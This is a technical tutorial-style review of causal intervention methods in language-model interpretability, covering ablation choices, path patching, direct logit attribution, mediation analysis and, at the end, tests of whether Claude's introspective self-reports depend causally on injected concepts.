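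Resample ablation always inserts a value that the component actually produces, but it takes several runs per prompt because a single draw provides little information. Its characteristic failure is that the inserted value passes wrong information to the rest of the network. This gets worse when the two inputs have different structures, since activations then land on positions where they don't belong. Li and Janson (2024) observed this in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, where the loss from resampling was relatively high on the indirect object task, whose sentences come from many templates, and relatively low on a task about completing years ("The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18"), which has a single template.

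A common remedy is to take the replacement value from a matched input, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation and consider it the best of the older methods where it is available. But researchers have to design the matching for each task, and sometimes there is no good match. For example, adding "not" after "is" in "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one position. A matched input also shares most of its words with x, so the replacement can still carry useful information about x.

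### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement does damage. In *deletion*, later components lose information about the input x. In *spoofing*, the replacement gives them misleading information. It may make x look like a different input, or it may conflict with information from the remaining components, producing a combination that did not occur in training.

In the example, the 0.33 from mean ablation comes entirely from deletion. Resampling adds 0.43 to this by making "Mary" prompts look like "John" prompts and vice versa. Zero ablation adds 9.31 to the 0.33 by supplying a value that the later components otherwise never receive.

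A researcher who wants to know how much a component's information matters would like to measure deletion alone. Li and Janson's proposal is to search for the constant that does the least harm,

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; A = a), M(X))],

where the average runs over the inputs of the task and L compares the ablated network's output with the intact network's. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss. If the replacement is random, its loss is an average over the losses of various constants, and an average is never below its smallest member. So whatever zero, mean or resample ablation costs beyond the optimum must, they argue, be spoofing.

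If the later computation is linear and L is squared error, the best constant a* is the mean. In the example with the extra neuron, a* is instead 9.5 or 10.5, where the neuron is inactive and the ablation loss is 0.45.

Li and Janson ablated every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the indirect object task. The third column below gives the loss under optimal ablation divided by the loss under that row's method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking agrees with the ranking from matched inputs.

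| Replacement | Mean loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with matched inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched input | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By their reasoning, spoofing accounts for about 89% of a typical component's measured importance under zero ablation and two thirds under mean ablation. Matched inputs and optimal constants give nearly the same result for the median component, but their mean losses differ by a factor of eight, so a few components must account for most of that gap.

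Li and Janson also tried the method on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. In the usual experiment, a researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", restores one group of components to its clean values and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" comes back. With noise, restoring five consecutive attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%, and layers that probably don't matter still appeared to recover 7.0% on average. When they replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant instead, the maximum rose to 42.6% and the average for the layers that probably don't matter fell to 1.7%.

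Optimal ablation uses the constant that helps the rest of the network most, and Li and Janson concede that this may activate mechanisms the intact network wasn't using. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. That seems too optimistic, given that Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads in this model on this task. A small loss under optimal ablation shows that the network can perform the task without the component's information, but not that it normally does so.

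Finding a* also requires an optimization for each component, and when several components are ablated together, the best constant for each depends on which others are ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the procedure becomes intractable as models grow.

Mueller and colleagues' results for optimal ablation are lukewarm. They searched for circuits by using gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection, then scored how far the circuits' behavior was from the full model's, with 0 as the best score. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with matched inputs scored 0.03, those found with means scored 0.29, and those found with optimal constants scored 0.30. This is weaker evidence against optimal ablation than it looks, because the scoring also used matched inputs, which favors circuits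 found the same way. Mueller and colleagues also learned the constants separately, whereas Li and Janson recommend learning them jointly with the circuit. Still, optimal ablation doesn't always give a circuit the best score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 0.956 of the model's logit difference under mean ablation, 0.906 under optimal ablation and 0.644 under resampling.

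### A case in which the choice mattered little

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They ablated one such head in the language model Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text. Wherever this raised the model's loss, they checked what the head had been doing there: giving a successor, completing an acronym, copying an earlier word or choosing a larger number.

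They did this with both mean and resample ablation, and for direct, indirect and total effects. Each percentage is the share of the head's total benefit that came from giving successors.

| Effect | Mean | Resample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

Changing the replacement moved the share by at most about five percentage points, while changing which paths could carry the effect moved it by more than thirty. The shares for the other behaviors were similarly stable wherever Gould and colleagues gave figures for both methods. Their conclusion that giving successors is this head's main direct contribution does not depend on the replacement.

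This result may not generalize. Gould and colleagues compared shares, which can stay the same while the absolute effects change. They also didn't test zero ablation, and both methods they tested preserve a constant like the 10 in the example.

Rankings of components can be less stable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single ablations pick out the backup heads in GPT-2 small, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The score was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. Ranking heads by their effect after other heads had been ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974, whichever replacement was used. So changing the experiment's design can improve the ranking more than choosing a better replacement value.

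### Activations that no input produces

An ablation combines a new value for one component with the original values of others, and perhaps no input would produce that combination. If so, it's unclear why the network's response should reveal anything about how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how hard such combinations are to avoid. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius r. Measured from the circle's center, one input puts them at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). A patch that combines the first neuron's value from the first run with the second neuron's value from the second run gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the center and outside the circle. With enough patches, the activations will leave any region except a box aligned with the axes, where each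 neuron's range doesn't depend on the other's value. Grant and colleagues also measured three popular intervention methods on real models, and all three produced activations that diverged from the natural ones.

Divergence is harmless if the next weight matrix W maps the change v to zero, because then W(h + v) = Wh and the change can't affect anything after that point. Harmful divergence activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a network whose score is the sum of three neurons, with a positive score meaning class A. Natural inputs of class A activate neuron 1 or neuron 2, and those of class B activate none of the three. If an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to the two class B activations, the network classifies both as class A. But in one of the two cases, the only active neuron is neuron 3, which is silent on every natural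 input. The experiment supports the experimenter's hypothesis, but in that case through a mechanism that plays no part in the network's normal behavior.

Mean ablation is also unreliable in this network, because the average of the two natural class A activations scores exactly 0 and so is not itself a class A activation.

A divergent activation can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives class A at some settings of a context variable and an unrelated third class at others. At some of these other settings, no natural activation would produce the third class. Because nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far their interventions diverge and to repeat them in several contexts.

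Li and Janson reply that a ban on unnatural activations would rule out nearly every intervention. A neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the others in its layer, so changing any neuron alone gives a combination that essentially never occurs. They would instead ask whether the replacement spoofs later components, giving them false information about the input. This test permits unnatural values that make no difference downstream, but it can rule out a natural value taken from the wrong prompt, like the one resampling supplied in the example. It seems the better standard, although it's harder to apply because spoofing is not as easy to measure as distance from natural activations.

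Some studies are about the unnatural state itself. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) sets activations to what they would be if the effects of two factors added up, and defends this as the smallest displacement that answers its causal question. It still reports how large the displacement is.

Other researchers try to show that divergence can't explain their results. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), activations at two neighboring token positions stayed equally close to their clean values (cosine similarity 0.999), yet patching one position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and patching the other restored none. This rules out general disruption as the explanation, but a hidden path that starts at only one of the positions could still account for the difference.

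*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, automates the check. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation a if √((a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)), its distance from the mean μ scaled by the covariance Σ, is more than 2. It then labels the flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output, and harmless otherwise. Both rules are doubtful. For a vector of 64 numbers, even draws from the fitted Gaussian lie about 8 from the mean on this scale, so the default threshold would flag ordinary activations. The 10% rule can mislabel patches because a large effect can travel along the normal path and a dormant change has no visible effect.

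We don't yet know how often hidden paths matter in trained models. Grant and colleagues built their harmful cases by hand and say they have no principled way to recognize harmful divergence for an arbitrary claim. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers have disagreed about how common dormant paths are in practice. It also cites a finding that patching estimates include more interaction effects as patched activations get further from clean ones. This is a reason to prefer replacements close to the clean value, however common dormant paths are.

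### Choosing a replacement and reporting it

To test whether a component carries a particular piece of information, such as which name occurs twice, the best replacements are its values on matched inputs, or averages of those values, because they change that information and little else. Where no matched inputs exist, or where the question is how well the network could do without the component, optimal ablation is better if the researcher has enough compute. Random resampling suits a hypothesis that predicts no change, for example that a head responds identically to all sentences with the same grammar. Zero ablation shows what happens if someone deletes the head and puts nothing in its place. It is hard to defend as a measure of what information a head carries unless zero is close to the head's usual output.

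*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that papers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit. Readers need all three to tell what an ablation removed. Researchers should also report the number of draws used for resampling and how they computed averages at each token position. If prompts differ in length, the average at the last position of the longest prompt comes from that prompt alone and so reveals information about it. Li and Janson encountered this problem and pooled the later positions to avoid it.

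Repeating the experiment with a second replacement is an easy check, but researchers should test the difference between the two results directly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an effect that was statistically significant under resampling but not under the alternatives, yet a direct comparison in one model found no significant difference between resampling and either alternative after correction for multiple tests. The uncorrected p-values were 0.22 for resampling against zeros and 0.037 for resampling against means.

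## Freezing every other component to isolate a direct effect

To measure a component's direct effect, a researcher ablates it, resets every other variable to its clean value and reads off the output. For a change of Z from z to z′, McGrath and colleagues write this as

DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u | do(Z = z)),

where M is every variable except Z and Y, and m(u) is the set of values those variables take in the clean run. Without M = m(u), this would be the formula for the total effect. In the small network, it corresponds to freezing both B and C, which gives A a direct effect of −1.

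### Direct logit attribution

In a transformer, a researcher can usually get this number without running the ablated network at all. Suppose M includes the outputs of all the other heads and MLP layers, and also the normalization scale σ. Ablating Z then changes a single term in the final residual stream. When we subtract the clean logits, all the other terms cancel:

DE = (z′ − z)GW/σ.

With zero ablation, z′ is 0 and the direct effect is −zGW/σ. The component's *direct logit attribution* is zGW/σ, the amount each logit would fall if we zeroed the component and froze everything else. The other components' terms cancel, so their frozen values affect the result only through σ.

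Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, G leaves them unchanged, and the unembedding vectors are (3, 1) for "Mary" and (1, 2) for "John". The logit difference is then the dot product of the stream with (2, −1), divided by σ. Two heads, H and K, write to the stream, and then an MLP writes to it.

| Component | Output | Contribution to "Mary" minus "John" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token embedding | (0, 1) | −0.2 |
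| Head H | (4, −2) | 2 |
| Head K | (1, 2) | 0 |
| MLP | (2, 0) | 0.8 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 2.6 |

Here σ is √((7² + 1²)/2) = 5, so H contributes (2 × 4 + 1 × 2)/5 = 2. Zeroing H with everything else frozen would lower the logit difference from 2.6 to 0.6. (If σ were free to change, it would drop to 3 and the logit difference would fall by only 1.6.)

The method needs only one clean run to score every component, so it works on large models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP. The model had to answer multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the correct option. Of the 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter, averaged over 128 prompts.

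They first subtracted the average logit of A, B, C and D, so a component that raised all four letters equally scored zero. This suits a study of how the model picks one letter over another. Studying how the model comes to answer with a letter at all would require subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary instead.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits the sum further by dividing each head's contribution among the tokens the head attends to.

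If the replacement isn't zero, direct logit attribution differs from the direct effect. Suppose H writes (1, −1) on the corrupted input, which contributes 0.6. Its direct effect is then 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, although its attribution is still 2. McGrath and colleagues expect a well-chosen replacement's own contribution to be negligible.

Direct logit attribution can differ from the direct effect measured by resampling when a component writes much the same thing on every input. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a head in the first layer of a small four-layer transformer. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head's attribution favored "bottom" over "top", which seemed to show that it helped the model find the answer. But its attribution hardly changed when they fed it 300 unrelated texts. Replacing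 its output on this prompt with its output on another text would therefore have a direct effect close to zero. Six of the eight heads in the third layer also write roughly the negative of this head's output, together erasing about 91% of it.

### Why only the last position counts

A component that writes at an earlier position, like the Duplicate Token Heads, can affect the prediction only through a later attention head. Because that head is frozen, the earlier component's direct effect is exactly zero, no matter what replaces its output.

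Direct effects show which components write the answer into the final sum, but not where those components got their information. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) faced this problem in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They studied sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 32. The largest direct contributors were the MLPs of the last four layers and one attention head. An MLP cannot read other positions, so some other component must have moved the 32 to the end of the sentence. To find out which, the researchers had to measure the direct effect of one component on another.

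### Path patching

Path patching measures this. Wang and colleagues introduced it for the indirect object task, and their version works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean sentence and on the corrupted one, and store all the activations.
2. Choose a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver. The receiver is either the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of some later heads.
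3. Run the clean sentence again with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Recompute the MLP layers and the normalizations.
4. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
5. Run the clean sentence once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the recorded value. Recompute everything after it.
6. Compare the logit difference with the clean run's, and average over at least a couple of hundred pairs of sentences.

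Step 3 isolates the sender's direct effect on the receiver, relative to the attention heads. Step 5 then measures the *total* effect of the change in the receiver. A path-patching score therefore combines both effects, and it can be low either because the sender hardly changes the receiver or because the change in the receiver hardly affects the output. The score measures a direct effect on the output only when the receiver is the final residual stream, because only the last normalization and the unembedding come after it.

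The procedure is easy to repeat. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) first patches each head's path to the logits, then makes the heads with the largest effects the new receivers, and continues backwards through the network in the same way.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Its output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, in which x occurs four times, once for each path. If we give every occurrence its own copy,

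f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀,

we can feed the corrupted input to x₃ alone and so change only the path through f₀ and then f₁. This means computing f₀ twice, on different inputs.

The number of copies grows quickly. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can skip the heads or go through one of the twelve, and then skip the MLP or go through it. This gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths, even without distinguishing token positions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* says this approach is often intractable for that reason. In practice, researchers test a few paths or large groups of them.

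### What each version freezes

Versions of path patching differ mainly in how they treat the components between the sender and the receiver. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a simpler version that changes a single connection. The researcher replaces x with x − A(clean) + A(corrupted), where x is the receiver's input and A is the sender's output. Every other component still sends the receiver its clean-run output, so the MLPs are in effect frozen. Lieberum and colleagues intervene on connections in the same way.

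Hanna and colleagues list each path all the way to the logits. Patching the path from MLP 10 to the logits leaves the input of layer 11 unchanged. To include MLP 10's effect through MLP 11, they have to add that path explicitly.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) swaps a component's output inside the final sum, just before the last normalization, so σ can still change. At the other extreme, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes nothing between the two heads, and acknowledges that its scores therefore do not establish direct communication between them.

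| Version | Between sender and receiver | After the receiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct logit attribution | everything frozen | σ frozen |
| *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning* | everything frozen | σ recomputed |
| Nanda; Lieberum and colleagues | everything frozen | everything recomputed |
| Hanna and colleagues | frozen except along listed paths | changes only along listed paths |
| Wang and colleagues | other heads frozen, MLPs and normalizations recomputed | everything recomputed |
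| *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces* | nothing frozen | everything recomputed |

Freezing the MLPs can reverse a ranking of components. Suppose the MLP in the two-entry example reads only the second entry of the stream, r. It writes (2r, 0) if r is positive and nothing otherwise. Normally r is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so the MLP writes (2, 0), as in the table of contributions. With the MLP frozen, zeroing H lowers the logit difference by 2 and zeroing K has no effect.

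If the MLP is recomputed while σ stays at 5, removing H raises r to 3 and the MLP writes (6, 0). This makes up for most of the loss, so the logit difference falls by only 0.4. Without K, the second entry is −1, the MLP writes nothing and the logit difference falls by 0.8. A researcher who freezes MLPs would therefore draw an arrow to the logits from H but not from K, while one who recomputes them would draw both arrows and call K the more important head.

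In the greater-than task, the graph shows the comparison of years only if the MLPs are frozen. Hanna and colleagues found that the attention heads mostly raise the logit of the start year, 32 in the example, while MLPs 9 and 10 (counting layers from 0) raise the logits of later years. By patching paths into the MLPs, they traced MLP 9's input to one head in its own layer and MLP 8's to six heads in layers 5 to 8. If they had left the MLPs free, as Wang and colleagues did, the graph would have had arrows from these heads straight to the logits. Those arrows would have been correct for a graph of heads alone, but they would not have shown the MLPs' comparison of the years.

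Circuits found under the two treatments are also hard to compare. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) treats Hanna and colleagues' original circuit, which leaves out most MLPs, as distinct from a circuit with the same heads and all the MLPs. The original scored 0.727, and the version with all the MLPs scored 0.768.

Freezing can also be too strict in a model that has no MLPs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction heads in a model with two attention layers. These heads continue repeated text by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. They first hypothesized that the values these heads copy depend only on the embedding of the copied token, with no first-layer head in between. To test this, they fed a different text into all the other paths to the values and measured how much the model's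 loss changed. The hypothesis scored 64.1%, on a scale where 100% means no change and 0% means as much change as corrupting everything that passes through the induction heads.

Adding eight paths in which a first-layer head reads the same token and passes it on raised the score to 86.2%. The same change raised the score for the queries from 48.7% to 72.6%. Much of the induction heads' information about a token therefore reaches them through other heads, even though it never leaves the token's position.

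### Tracing the indirect object circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues built most of their circuit by repeating path patching backwards from the output, using the three-name sentences as corrupted inputs. They write head 6 in layer 9 as 9.6, counting both layers and heads from 0.

| Receiver | Sender's position | Heads found | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final residual stream | last word | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name Mover |
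| Final residual stream | last word | 10.7, 11.10 (opposite sign) | Negative Name Mover |
| Queries of the Name Movers | last word | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-Inhibition |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | second "John" | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate Token |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | second "John" | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction |
| Keys of the Induction Heads | word after first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous Token |

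The first round tested all 144 heads, and only a few in the last layers had a large effect. Since the MLPs were not frozen, the Name Mover Heads might still have acted through them, but a second test makes it unlikely that they acted only that way. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and unembedded the result. For each of the three Name Mover Heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This calculation leaves out all later MLPs, so the heads' output already favors the name they copy.

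The MLPs do matter to the task as a whole. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer had little effect, but ablating all of those together reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. Some arrows between heads may therefore represent effects that depend partly on MLPs.

For the second round, Wang and colleagues chose the queries of the Name Mover Heads over the keys and values. The values seemed only to copy names, and the keys at "Mary" come so early in the sentence that they probably contain little about the task. This is a reasonable guess, but they would have missed a head that acted only through the keys.

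Patching all four S-Inhibition Heads at once moved the Name Movers' attention from "Mary" toward the first "John". To find out what these heads transmit, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences and let the change affect the rest of the network. The position of the first "John" is evidently a stronger signal than which name is repeated. Reversing the position information took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while replacing the information about the repeated name with a random name lowered it only to 2.45.

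The third round showed why it helps to patch values and keys separately. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 affect the S-Inhibition Heads in two ways, supporting the right answer through the values and working against it through the keys. These effects would have partly cancelled if both inputs had been patched together. Patching the keys also revealed three weaker heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which Wang and colleagues added to the Duplicate Token and Induction groups.

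Going backwards saves a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 possible connections if we count queries, keys and values separately. Nanda used gradients to estimate the effects of all these connections at once, multiplying the change in each sender's output by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to each receiver's input. This is a linear approximation to the effect of changing one connection at a time.

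Nanda's version recovered several of the same links, including those from the Induction Heads to the values of 8.6 and from the S-Inhibition Heads to the queries of 9.9. Since this version excludes paths through MLPs, those links do not depend on letting the MLPs change. But Induction Head 5.5 appeared to have no inputs. The method can detect a connection only if the sending component's output differs between the clean and corrupted sentences. Nanda's sentences differed only in the second mention of a name, and the Previous Token Heads act earlier in the sentence, so their output was the same in both.

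### Components that act through others

Only five heads stood out in the first round of the trace, although the circuit has 26. A component that affects the output only through later components has a direct effect near zero, however much the model depends on it. For example, head 18 of layer 24 in Chinchilla had a small direct effect on the correct letter, but Lieberum and colleagues found a large spike in its total effect. The head moves information about the correct answer to the last position, where later heads use it to decide which letter to attend to. McGrath and colleagues likewise found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

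Even a component late in the network may have no direct effect on the output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, describes late heads in a Gemma model whose direct logit attribution was zero. On one type of problem, ablating them still changed how strongly the model favored the sign it wrote, because they acted through later MLPs.

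*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that a learned linear map could in principle correct direct logit attribution for the rescaling by σ and for later attention heads, but not for MLPs, because they are nonlinear. This somewhat overstates what a linear map can do for attention heads. An attention head is linear in what it reads only as long as its attention pattern stays the same, and the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing attention patterns.

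The alternative is to measure the total effect as well and subtract the direct effect from it. With σ fixed, the logits are a sum of the components' contributions, so the total effect equals the direct effect plus the effect of changes in all later components. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning* computes its indirect effects by this subtraction. A large remainder shows that a component acts through others, but doesn't identify which ones.

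The remainder can also have the opposite sign. In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, though they suspected, without testing it, that later layers weaken logits that are too strong. In GPT-2 small, the eight Backup Name Mover Heads had little direct effect while the Name Mover Heads were working. Wang and colleagues found them only by ablating the three Name Mover Heads and repeating the first round of the trace.

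## Freezing selected components to test a proposed route

When a component acts through others, a researcher often already suspects which ones. To test them, they ablate the component twice, once with everything downstream free to react and once with the suspected mediators frozen at their clean values. The mediated fraction is the share of the effect that freezing removes:

M = 1 − (effect with the mediators frozen)/(effect with nothing frozen).

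### Why the shares do not add up

For the small network, where ablating A lowers Y by 2, M depends on which paths the freezing removes:

| Frozen | Contribution of the removed paths | Remaining fall in Y | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | −0.5 − 1.5 = −2 | 4 | −1 |
| B and C | 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The separate shares for B and C add up to −0.25, but the share for the pair is 0.5. They differ because freezing either component blocks the path from A through B and then C, so adding the separate shares counts that path twice. The path contributes −1.5 to a total of 2, which is a share of −0.75. Subtracting that share once gives −0.25 − (−0.75) = 0.5.

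For the same reason, C has no single share. Freezing C alone changes M by −1, but freezing C when B is already frozen changes M by only −0.25, from 0.75 to 0.5. When one suspected mediator feeds another, a researcher has to freeze them together to measure their joint share.

C's share is negative because its reaction opposes the rest of the effect. M can also be greater than 1. If A had no direct path to Y, ablating A would lower Y by 1 with nothing frozen but raise Y by 0.5 with B frozen, so M would be 1.5.

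An M of 0 is ambiguous, because two paths through the same mediator can cancel. M is undefined when the total effect is zero, as in Woodward's example of exact cancellation. When the total effect is close to zero, a small change in it produces a large change in M, so it helps to report both effects along with the fraction.

### One head in an astronomy model

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* used this test on AION-1, a transformer trained on sky surveys. The model estimates a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from brightness measurements and images. Most of the images' benefit depends on one attention head in the first of twelve blocks. For the 20% of galaxies most dimmed by dust, zeroing this head lowered R² from 0.863 to 0.754, slightly below the 0.774 that the model reaches without images.

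The head might have worked by passing its output to a few later heads. To find candidates, the researchers used gradients to estimate the effect of zeroing each of the model's 144 heads, then zeroed the five later heads that looked most important for dusty galaxies. Four of them had effects above a preset threshold.

The M of 0.030 for these four heads has an interval from −0.006 to 0.064, so they may carry none of the effect.

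Path patching gave similar results. Over the full test set, cutting the connection from the first head to any one of the four reproduced at most 7% of the first head's effect. Each cut did change the receiving head's output, by 79% to 105% of its normal size, but that change barely affected the redshift estimate.

### Why freezing needs controls

The four control heads came from the same two blocks as the suspects, and their M was −0.041 (interval −0.051 to −0.032). Freezing them shifts the result by about as much as freezing the suspects does, so the suspects' 0.030 is not enough to establish a small but real route.

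The study's explanation is that freezing changes the computation even when the frozen heads do not mediate the effect. But freezing the control heads mattered only because they react to the ablation, offsetting about 4% of the damage, so strictly they are mediators in a weak sense. The control is useful because it shows how large M gets for ordinary heads.

These controls were weak because the researchers used only one set of four heads and picked heads with especially small estimated effects on the output. Several sets drawn at random from the same layers would show how much M varies by chance. But weak controls should make the suspected heads look more important by comparison, so they don't undermine a negative result. Even if we attribute the whole gap between 0.030 and −0.041 to the suspected heads, it is only 7% of the effect.

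The result rules out those four heads as the main route, but the other 128 heads in later blocks and all the MLP layers were not frozen. The first head's output may also reach the final readout directly through the residual stream.

Many weak mediators are a serious possibility, because effects in this model can be much larger jointly than separately. The first head writes at 576 image positions. Zeroing it only at positions near the center of the image reproduced 3.0% of the effect that zeroing it everywhere has on dusty galaxies, and zeroing it only at the remaining positions reproduced 41.9%. Together, these add up to less than half of the full effect. Later heads each look unimportant when tested alone, but they could also have a much larger effect jointly. Freezing all the later heads together, and then all the later MLPs, would test this.

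### Whether a self-report depends on the state it describes

Language models sometimes make statements about their own internal states. Whether such a statement is more than a plausible guess depends on how the state influences it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set four criteria for calling a report introspective:

1. Accuracy: the report describes the state correctly.
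2. Grounding: the report causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. Internality: the influence does not run through text that the model has already produced.
4. Metacognitive representation: the report comes from an internal representation of the state, and does not just translate the state into words.

If a model keeps mentioning the sea, reads its own answer and concludes that it must be thinking about the sea, that conclusion does not meet the internality requirement, because an outside reader could draw it from the same text.

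All of these criteria except accuracy are claims about causal paths. Grounding requires the state to have a total effect on the report. Internality requires some effect to remain when the earlier text is held fixed, so the state must be a direct cause of the report relative to a variable set containing the state, the earlier text and the report. The metacognitive criterion also requires a mediator inside the network that represents the state as a state.

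### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey tested Claude models by changing their activations directly. To get a vector for a word such as "justice", he recorded the model's activations on a request to talk about justice and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the residual stream while it answered. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept.

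At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. With no injection, the released models gave no false reports in 100 trials. Random vectors worked less well, leading to detection in only 9 of 100 trials even when scaled to the size of a concept vector at four times the usual strength.

The injection continued throughout the response, so the vector was present at the position where the model chose its first word. It could have pushed the answer toward "yes" through the residual stream alone. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

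*Latent Introspection* (2026) removed this direct path by injecting concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation. The vector was no longer being added when the model answered, so the injection could affect the answer's first word only through attention to stored states. The 32-billion-parameter model still gave "no" as its most likely answer, but the injection shifted the probabilities. Its answers about which of nine concepts had been injected carried up to 1.66 bits of information, about half of the maximum. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

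### The causal-bypassing objection

An intervention can change a state and also produce an accurate report of it by some other path. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, give the example of training a model to take risks. The training may also store the sentence "I am risk-seeking", which the model would then repeat even if its tendency to take risks disappeared. Similarly, injecting a vector for "bread" may simply cause the model to talk about bread. Such an intervention violates Woodward's third condition, as the placebo effect does in the drug trial.

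Morris and Plunkett thought that Lindsey's detection question avoided the problem. A vector for "bread" has nothing to do with the idea of being injected, so they saw no way for it to cause a report of an injection except through the altered state. Naming the concept is much weaker evidence, because the vector could produce the name directly.

A commenter on the post suggested a possible route from an injected vector to a claim of having detected a thought. The vector might make the model more likely to mention the concept soon, and the claim would be a convenient way to introduce it. Similarly, a playwright who has bet $1,000 that the word "aardvark" will fit naturally into a play might write a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything. The playwright has the patient say "yes" because the next line can then mention an aardvark.

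Another commenter replied by describing a follow-up by Lindsey. The new prompt asked the model to describe the injected thought if it detected one, and otherwise to talk about any concept it liked. The model could now mention the concept even after saying "no", which removed the supposed reason for saying "yes". Claude Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

The first commenter accepted this as decent evidence but wanted more experiments. That seems right, because with 50 trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 31%. Bypassing could therefore explain some of the original detections, though probably not all of them. The commenter also suggested a harder test, which is to tell the model that any injected thought will be about a certain topic and then inject a different one. An inclination to mention the injected concept would then push the model toward answering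 "no".

### Freezing the route from injection to report

Changing the prompt tests a bypass from outside the network. A researcher can also look for the route inside the network by using the injection in place of the ablation and freezing suspected mediators at their values from a run without an injection.

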